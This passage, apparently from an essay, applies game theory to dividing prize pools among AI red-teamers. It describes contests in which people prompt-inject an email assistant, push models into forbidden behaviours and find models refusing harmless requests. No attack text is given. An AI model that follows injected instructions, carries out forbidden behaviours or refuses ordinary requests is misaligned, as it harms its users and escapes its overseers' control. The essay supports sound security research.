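| Chloe | $0 | $4,000 |
| Ana and Ben | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Ana and Chloe | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Ben and Chloe | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $22,000 | $22,000 |

The two games differ only in what Chloe is worth alone. In the bankruptcy game, Ana and Ben claim $36,000 between them, which uses up the pool and leaves her nothing. But both of them are claiming F1 and F2, which are worth only $18,000 when counted once, and that would leave $4,000 for F3. The bankruptcy game misses this because a claim is a single number and doesn't record that nobody else found F3. Chloe's value alone has a weight of one third in her Shapley value, so the bankruptcy game pays her about $1,333 less and pays Ana and Ben about $667 more each.

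Other bankruptcy rules have the same problem. In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that some puzzling divisions in the Babylonian Talmud match the nucleolus of the bankruptcy game, the split that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible. When the estate is less than half of the total claims, this rule gives everyone an equal amount, except that no one gets more than half of their claim. *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (2020) uses bankruptcy rules to divide credit for a sale among advertisements. It argues that the Shapley value "does not have good properties as a bankruptcy solution" and considers other rules, including proportional division and equal losses.

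| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the coverage game | $7,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Random arrival | $7,667 | $7,667 | $6,667 |
| Talmud rule (nucleolus) | $7,333 | $7,333 | $7,333 |
| Proportional to claims | $7,615 | $7,615 | $6,769 |
| Equal losses | $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

None of the bankruptcy rules pays Chloe more than Ana. The same is true of any other rule that depends only on the claims and never pays a smaller claim more than a larger one.

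Claims are also a misleading measure of whether the pool is large enough. A pool of $26,000 would cover all three findings with $4,000 to spare, but it is only half of the $52,000 in claims. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that when the pool is half of total claims, random arrival pays everyone half of their claim, which is $9,000 each for Ana and Ben and $8,000 for Chloe.

Under random arrival, the differences between people disappear when the pool is smaller than every claim. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) notes that one may consider a claim larger than the whole estate unreasonable, and the bankruptcy game ignores the excess. All three claims would exceed a $12,000 pool, so the game would treat the three red-teamers as identical and random arrival would pay them $4,000 each. Scaling would pay Ana and Ben about $3,818 each and Chloe about $4,364.

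One could repair O'Neill's rule by letting each person, on arrival, take the worth of their new findings instead of their whole claim, until the pool runs out. This gives the Shapley value of the game in which a coalition is worth the smaller of v(S) and B. With a $22,000 pool and only the original three, the shares are $7,000, $7,000 and $8,000. When Eva brings her $22,000 finding, Ana, Ben and Chloe get $5,000 each and Eva gets $7,000. The original three get more than they would under scaling, but Eva gets less than a third of the pool for half of the total worth. With a $12,000 pool and the original three, the repaired rule also gives each person $4,000. Scaling is probably better for most contests because it keeps the proportions between people and needs only the w/n shares.

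The bankruptcy model suits a company that promised every finder the full price, even for duplicates, and then ran out of money. The claims would be debts, and the company would owe Ana $18,000 even if Ben had found the same flaws.

### LLMail-Inject's points and prizes

AI contests tend to divide their pools by points and rankings. LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft organised with two research institutes, ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it take an action its user hadn't requested. The contest had 40 levels, each a different combination of scenario, defence and language model.

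Under the official rules from Microsoft, a team earned the following points for a level:

max(30,000, 40,000 × 0.95ⁱ) × 0.85ᵐ

Here i is the number of teams that had already solved the level, and m is the number that solved it by the end. Whenever another team solved a level, everyone's points for it fell by 15%. If three teams solve a level, the points are as follows:

| Team | Order-adjusted score | Final points | Equal split of 40,000 |
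|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40,000 | 24,565 | 13,333 |
| Second | 38,000 | 23,337 | 13,333 |
| Third | 36,100 | 22,170 | 13,333 |
| Total | | 70,072 | 40,000 |

A sole solver would have received 34,000 points. The first team therefore loses much less to its rivals than under an equal split, where a second solver alone would halve its points. Because each team's points fall so slowly, the total for a level rises until five teams have solved it, when it reaches about 80,300.

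Other competitions score problems by how many entrants solve them. *CodeArena* (2025), a platform that ranks AI models by their programming, splits each problem's base score equally among the models that solve it, which is the w/n rule. This is meant to keep leaked or very easy problems from influencing the ranking. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest closer to LLMail-Inject, in which teams tried to extract secrets from defended models. The contest gave bonuses to the first few teams to guess a secret, but the organisers modified the scoring for the first 96 hours to make time zones matter less.

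LLMail-Inject used points only to rank teams, not to divide the pool proportionally. The top four teams received $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the first two teams solved 36 levels each and the next two solved 35 each. The more than 200 other teams received no money.

This scheme breaks symmetry in two ways. Two teams that solve the same levels get different points depending on the order, and the ranking turns a small difference in points into a gap of $1,000 or more. Points are additive across levels, but the prizes aren't, because they depend on rank. The scheme also breaks strong monotonicity. If a new team solves levels that the fourth-placed team didn't and overtakes it, the fourth-placed team loses its $1,000 even though its marginal contributions haven't changed. Efficiency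 fails too, since the prizes total $10,000 whatever the attacks are worth.

The organisers accepted these drawbacks for practical reasons. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMail-Inject* that the scoring had to produce an unambiguous ranking that anyone could verify, with more points for early solutions and for levels that few teams solved. They gave later solvers at least 75% of the maximum order-adjusted score so that teams wouldn't give up on levels that many others had solved.

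That floor makes sense because the organisers wanted data, and a second team's attack on a solved level could still be new. In a second round with $6,000 in prizes, they sought novelty more directly by blocking successful attacks from the first round and close paraphrases of them. The two rounds produced 461,640 attempts from 839 participants, at about 3.5 cents in prize money per attempt.

### Gray Swan's several leaderboards

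Gray Swan's 2025 challenge spread its money over more people and more kinds of achievement. Participants attacked 22 AI models and tried to get each to perform 44 forbidden behaviours, which the organisers released in four waves. A success was called a break, and it counted once per person, model and behaviour. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the $171,800 pool as follows:

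| Part of the pool | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | Those with the most breaks, with ties decided by speed |
| Quantity pools | $45,000 | Everyone with breaks, in proportion to their number |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a wave |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each to the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
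| First-time breakers | $5,000 | $100 each to the first 50 newcomers with a break |

The quantity pools come closest to a Shapley split. They held $15,000 for the first two waves together and $15,000 for each of the other two, divided equally among all breaks. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks would make each one worth $5. People with equal numbers of breaks receive equal amounts, and people with none receive nothing. But this is the proportional bankruptcy rule, with every break as a claim of the same size, so it ignores overlap. At $5 a break, a hundred people who break the same model on the same behaviour collect $500 between them, while someone who breaks a model that nobody else can break gets $5.

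Gray Swan (2025) counted 4,951 breaks of Llama 3.3 70B, the model attackers broke most easily, and 1,613 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, the most robust. If every combination of model and behaviour were a finding of equal worth, the average Shapley share for breaking Claude would be about three times the share for breaking Llama, but the quantity pools paid the same for a break of either model.

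Fixed pools also violate strong monotonicity and additivity, for the same reasons as scaling. Somebody else's break lowers the payout for every break in the same pool, so the payout depends on how busy that part of the contest was. The contest also had a $100 minimum payout. Gray Swan carried smaller totals over to future competitions, and 161 people received cash.

The leaderboards violated symmetry more visibly. Five people each broke 924 of the 968 possible combinations of model and behaviour, so any two of them shared at least 880 breaks. Gray Swan ranked the five by speed and paid them $2,000, $1,750, $1,500, $1,250 and $1,000 for their places in the overall ranking. Equal treatment would have given them $1,500 each. With all other prizes included, their totals ranged from about $3,660 to $9,262, and the person in fourth place earned the most.

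The organisers used several leaderboards so that they could reward different things without putting them on one scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, says the leaderboards encouraged "diverse attack strategies and skill levels". Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded, so the prizes came to less than $3 per success. The sponsoring AI companies received the full set of attacks, and the researchers turned 4,700 of them into a benchmark for testing other models.

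The benchmark also suggests a value function that would fit this kind of contest better than a simple coverage game. The researchers took up to five good attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, so a second or third break was still useful, while a sixth added little. If each of the first five is worth c, a combination is worth c times the number of people in the coalition who broke it, up to 5c. If n people broke it in total, each person's Shapley value for that combination is c when n is five or fewer, and 5c/n when it is more. This would give the organisers the repeated attacks they want and still pay more for models that few people can break.

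Pools have grown since then. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) opened in August with $100,000 for people who could manipulate AI agents in an online game. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's latest competition, which released new attack scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the strongest models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. With a fixed pool, the payment per break rises as breaks become rarer, so the organisers don't have to predict how hard the models will be to break. If a $15,000 quantity pool attracts 300 breaks instead of 3,000, each one pays $50 instead of $5.

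## How the split changes where red-teamers search

If a company announces its payment rule in advance, red-teamers can consider it when deciding where to look. The rule then affects how much their findings overlap, as well as how it divides their worth.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time to pursue one flaw. An easy one is worth $10,000 and another is worth $4,500, and each person is sure to find whichever they pursue. If they pursue different flaws, the company learns about both, which are worth $14,500 in total.

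Under the equal split, which is the Shapley value here, Ana and Ben pursue the same flaw. If Ana pursues the easy $10,000 flaw, Ben can earn $5,000 by finding it too or $4,500 by finding the other flaw alone, so he pursues it too. Ana faces the same choice, so neither reports the other flaw to the company.

| Rule | Ben's pay if he joins Ana | Ben's pay if he pursues the other flaw | Worth of what they find |
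|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $5,000 | $4,500 | $10,000 |
| First report, equally fast | $5,000 on average | $4,500 | $10,000 |
| First report, Ana twice as fast | $3,333 on average | $4,500 | $14,500 |
| Leave-one-out | $0 | $4,500 | $14,500 |

The first-report rule does no better when the two are equally fast. If Ana is twice as fast, Ben earns more by searching elsewhere, so unequal speed can spread people out. Leave-one-out payments separate them at any speed, because a duplicate earns nothing. Once they have separated, there are no duplicates, so the leave-one-out payments of $10,000 and $4,500 equal the Shapley values.

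### When a search can fail

Overlap can be useful because Ben might find the $10,000 flaw if Ana misses it. Let q be the chance that each person finds the flaw they pursue, independently of the other. If both pursue the $10,000 flaw, at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)².

| Chance q | Average worth found, both on the $10,000 flaw | Average worth found, separate |
|---|---|---|
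| 20% | $3,600 | $2,900 |
| 50% | $7,500 | $7,250 |
| 80% | $9,600 | $11,600 |
| 100% | $10,000 | $14,500 |

The company is better off if Ana and Ben search for different flaws only when q is above 55%. The equal split has both of them search for the $10,000 flaw at every value of q, so it gives the company a worse result only for flaws that people usually find. With leave-one-out payments, they switch to searching for different flaws at 55%, because Ben's average pay equals what his search adds to Ana's.

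The equal split does less damage for difficult jailbreaks than for easy flaws that many people can find. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, so few people passed every level that a second attempt at the same target was probably worth having.

### Covering games

Ana and Ben are playing what game theorists call a covering game. Each player chooses from their own list of flaws, and the result is worth the total value of all the flaws chosen, counting each flaw once. A coverage game, by contrast, values reports after people have made their choices. The payment rule is a function f(j), the fraction of a flaw's value that each of its j finders receives. The equal split is f(j) = 1/j.

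A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody can earn more by changing only their own. *Covering Games* (Gairing, 2010) notes that every covering game has one. One proof gives each flaw worth w a score of w × [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(j)], where j is the number of people pursuing it. When one person moves, the total score changes by exactly as much as that person's pay. Every profitable move therefore raises the total score, and because the number of combinations of choices is finite, the moves must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

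Under the equal split, the score is $15,000 when Ana and Ben both pursue the $10,000 flaw and $14,500 when they pursue separate flaws. Moving from separate flaws to the same one therefore raises the score, even though it lowers the value of what the company learns. Under leave-one-out payments, the score equals the value of what they find, so nobody can profit from a move that lowers that value.

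The price of anarchy is the worth of the worst equilibrium divided by the worth of the best possible assignment, so lower is worse. Here it is 10,000/14,500, or about 69%. A result in Vetta (2002), *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, guarantees at least one half in any covering game where a sole finder gets the full value, extra finders never raise anyone's pay, and the company never pays out more than a flaw is worth. The equal split meets these conditions.

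In an equilibrium of a covering game, each red-teamer earns at least as much as they would by switching to the flaw they would pursue under the best assignment. If nobody is pursuing that flaw, switching would pay its full value. Total pay is therefore at least the value of the flaws that red-teamers would find under the best assignment but miss in equilibrium. Total pay is also at most the value of the flaws they find in equilibrium, so the missed flaws can't be worth more than the found ones.

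The equal split can come close to this limit. Suppose ten red-teamers can each pursue one flaw. One flaw is worth $10,000 and nine others are worth $990 each. If all ten pursue the first, each earns $1,000 and nobody would earn more by switching. The company gets $10,000 worth of findings out of a possible $18,910, or 53%. With more people and proportionally smaller flaws, the figure approaches 50%.

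### Gairing's rule

Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Distributed Welfare Games*, treat payments as something to design so that the resulting game has good properties. Gairing did this for covering games and found the rule with the best worst-case guarantee when the payment for a flaw depends only on its value and the number of finders. With no limit on the number of players, it is

f(j) = (j − 1)! × [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(j − 1)!)] / (e − 1)

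where e is about 2.718. A sole finder gets the full value, each of two finders gets (e − 2)/(e − 1), or about 41.8%, and each of three gets about 25.4%. Every equilibrium then finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

This is enough to make Ana and Ben pursue different flaws. Sharing the $10,000 flaw would pay each of them about $4,180, which is less than the $4,500 from pursuing the other flaw. If the other flaw were worth only $4,000, they would both pursue the easy one again.

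If the company knew that at most two people could ever pursue the same flaw, Gairing's formula would give each of them exactly half. This is the equal split, so Ana and Ben would no longer separate. The equal split has the best worst-case guarantee for such games, two thirds, but that doesn't show much about how well the rule does in a particular game.

The guarantee comes from a trade-off. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, proved that for rules where extra finders never raise anyone's pay, the price of anarchy with no limit on overlap is

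1 / (1 + χ), where χ is the largest value of j × f(j) − f(j + 1)

When j people find the same flaw, each receives f(j). A high total payment, j × f(j), can do harm by keeping people on a crowded flaw. A low payment to a newcomer, f(j + 1), can also do harm, because sometimes a newcomer would free somebody else to move. Gairing's rule keeps the difference between these two payments at about 0.582 for every j.

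A newcomer can help by joining someone's search and prompting them to move to another flaw, but leave-one-out payments can discourage this. Suppose Ana can find X, worth $10,000, or Y, worth $9,900, while Ben can find only X or a minor flaw Z, worth $100. If Ana is on X, Ben would earn nothing by joining her, so he chooses Z. Ana has no reason to move, and the company gets findings worth $10,100. Under the equal split, Ben would join Ana on X for $5,000, and she would then move to Y, raising the total to $19,900.

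This game also has a good equilibrium under leave-one-out payments, with Ana on Y and Ben on X. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore look at the price of stability too, which compares the *best* equilibrium with the best possible assignment. For the same class of rules it is 1/(1 + the largest value of (j − 1) × f(j)). Their two formulas give the following guarantees, including for two rules from the discussion of fake accounts:

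| Rule | Each of two finders gets | Each of three finders gets | Worst equilibrium finds at least | Best equilibrium finds at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (Shapley) | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Banzhaf value | 50% | 25% | 57% | 67% |
| Code4rena's fractions | 42.5% | 24% | 62% | 67% |
| Gairing's rule | 41.8% | 25% | 63% | 63% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The equal split has the weakest guarantees in the table. Code4rena's discount for duplicates mostly fails to deter fake accounts, but it spreads people out nearly as well as Gairing's rule and would also separate Ana and Ben. Both results assume that a company pays those fractions in dollars, whereas Code4rena uses them to divide a fixed pool.

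The efficiency axiom limits the Shapley value by requiring it to pay out a flaw's full value. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite several studies in which it has the best price of anarchy among rules that always do so. Gairing's rule does better by withholding some of the money when findings overlap, so three people who find the same flaw together receive only about 76% of its value. But someone with one rival would still raise their share from 41.8% to 50.8% by opening a fake second account.

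Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe a rule that combines Gairing's 63% guarantee with a best equilibrium of 100%. It switches between Gairing's rule and leave-one-out payments, depending on the most valuable flaws that nobody is pursuing. A company looking for unknown flaws can't use this rule, because it doesn't know which valuable flaws are being missed.

### Choosing without seeing the others

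In a Nash equilibrium, each person's choice is the best one given what the others choose. In a contest with secret reports, Ana may not know what Ben is doing. Leave-one-out payments give them a reason to look for different flaws, but no way to agree on who looks for the $10,000 one.

Suppose each red-teamer picks a flaw at random, and both use the same probabilities. Under leave-one-out payments, the two choices pay equally well on average when each person picks the $10,000 flaw with probability 20/29, or about 69%. Together they then find flaws worth about $11,400 on average. Under Gairing's rule, the probability is about 96% and the average is about $10,300, hardly better than the $10,000 under the equal split.

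*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) proves that this advantage is general. In its model, all players choose a site to explore using the same probabilities. Such players achieve their best possible coverage when anyone alone at a site gets the full reward and people who meet there get nothing. Every other way of adjusting rewards for crowding gives strictly worse coverage, including harsher policies such as fining people for duplicates.

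But red-teamers would also earn much less under leave-one-out payments. Ana and Ben would each expect about $3,100 instead of the $5,000 they get under the equal split, and both might choose to work elsewhere.

Coordination may be an easier way to reduce duplicate work. For *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with the top five of 18,201 teams in a two-week hacking competition. These teams divided the work by specialty, which reduced duplication even though some members had never worked together before. Red-teamers working separately can't easily do this, but a company with a private programme could give each of them a different starting area, such as a language or a type of attack. It could then keep the equal split for any remaining duplicates.

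### Whether people search at all

How much duplicates earn also affects how many people take part. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a bounty in which each person knows their own search cost and decides only whether to take part. If several people find the same bug, one of them, chosen at random, wins the whole prize, so each finder's expected pay is the same as under the equal split.

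In a very large crowd, people with the lowest costs join until their expected pay only just covers those costs. If κ is the average number of participants, c the lowest cost of searching, V the prize and q each participant's chance of finding the bug, then

κ × c = V × (1 − e^(−qκ))

The left side is the total cost of searching, and the right side is the prize multiplied by the chance that somebody wins it. If a search costs $500, the prize is $12,000 and each participant has a 5% chance of finding the bug, about 7.5 people take part on average. The chance that at least one of them finds it is only 31%, however many people could take part. If more did, each person's expected share of the prize would be less than the $500 cost of searching.

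Gersbach and colleagues suggest planting an artificial bug with a separate prize. If the company moves $6,000 of the $12,000 to a planted bug that every participant will find, average participation rises to about 19.5 people and the chance that someone finds the real bug rises to 62%. The company's maximum payout is still $12,000, but its average payout rises from about $3,800 to $9,700. It could get the same result at the same average cost by raising the prize for the real bug to about $15,600, so planting a bug helps mainly when the company can't raise its budget. Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted bug is enough, and that it is most useful when real bugs are valuable and likely to exist.

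The model leaves out the choice of where to search. In practice, a red-teamer might find the planted bug and stop searching. The prize for that bug also can't come from a Shapley split, because reporting a flaw the company planted adds nothing to v.

Companies can also try to discourage duplicates directly, but this may backfire. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a study in *Management Science*, models a company and outside hackers who race to find a single flaw. Each competitor's chance of being first depends on their share of the total effort. The company pays only the first outsider to report the flaw, and some hackers may prefer to exploit it rather than report it. In one extension of the model, hackers who search harder also send more duplicate or invalid reports, and the company's staff have less time to search because they must check them.

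The study compares two remedies for unwanted reports. If the company penalises hackers for these reports, for example by lowering their reputation scores, they check their findings more carefully and have less time to search. This can reduce the company's payoff when its own staff are inefficient at finding flaws and the unwanted reports are few or easy to process. If the company instead gets better at handling the reports, its payoff rises as long as the improvement isn't too expensive.

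The model treats duplicates, like invalid reports, as containing no information. But duplicates are evidence of how easily attackers could find a flaw, and this strengthens the case against penalties. The model also leaves out the main benefit of paying less for duplicates: people may search elsewhere. A company would have to weigh that benefit against the time people spend trying to find out whether someone else has already reported a flaw.

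### What happened when Google raised its rewards

All of these models assume that people respond to money when deciding what to look for. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google, which raised many of its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for the most sensitive targets, Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive, Tier 3, stayed the same. The data covered 957 distinct bugs from 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024.

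The average number of bugs rose from 35.4 a month before the change to 48.3 afterwards. Wang and colleagues also tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, which would be better evidence that the rewards were the cause. The result for all bugs together was unclear, with an estimated jump of 10 a month and a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 28.

The evidence was stronger for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 bugs increased by 3.0 a month, and the test showed a statistically significant jump of 2.3. The share of bugs in Tier 2 fell by about half, which suggests some people moved from medium-value targets to better-paid ones. Two Google programmes that hadn't changed their rewards had no significant increase in any type of bug.

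Much of the increase in valuable bugs came from people who had taken part before the change. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters are much more responsive to rewards than people who come across a bug while using a product.

This supports the idea that payments steer searches, but it doesn't test the equal split. Google published its new prices, so everyone knew what a Tier 0 bug could earn. Under the equal split, a red-teamer's pay also depends on the number of finders, which they have to guess. The effect on their choices may therefore be weaker or less predictable. The study also counted each bug once, so it can't show whether the higher rewards led more people to find the same ones.

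### Whether AI tools increase overlap

Duplicates were common long before people used AI to look for bugs. Cuevas and colleagues cite earlier research that put them at 30–40% of submissions to bounty programmes. Atefi and colleagues found a lower rediscovery rate of 4–12% in browsers, but they counted flaws rather than submissions. If 90 flaws have one finder each and 10 have six each, only 10% of the flaws have a second finder, yet 50 of the 150 reports are duplicates.

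Similar tools could push these rates up, since people who give the same model the same code may get the same results. The daily duplicates on the Linux kernel's security list fit this explanation, but the list also receives far more reports than it used to, which alone would produce more duplicates.

The May 2026 Pwn2Own contest provides some further evidence. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that every team used language models somewhere in its work and many used coding agents for the initial search. The teams that attacked Claude Code found similar bugs, as did those that attacked Codex, though most of the Codex bugs counted as new.

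No comparison group worked without AI, so these results can't show that AI tools caused the overlap. Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in the coding agents to the same few root causes, including developer tools with too much power. Skilled people working by hand might have found similar bugs for that reason alone.

Ana and Ben had to choose one flaw each, but a red-teamer with a cheap automated tool can run it for $20 and still spend the week looking elsewhere. Suppose the tool always finds the same $10,000 flaw. Under the equal split, running it is worthwhile until 500 people have done so and each receives $20. Together they will have spent $10,000 to report one flaw. The first-report rule attracts the same number of people if everyone is equally likely to be first. Under the Banzhaf value, which halves each finder's pay with every extra finder, it is worthwhile for only nine people.

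Rather than change the rule, the company can more simply run the common tools itself before the contest opens and add whatever they find to its dated record of known flaws. Those flaws then earn nothing under the Shapley value, so red-teamers have a reason to look for something the tools miss.
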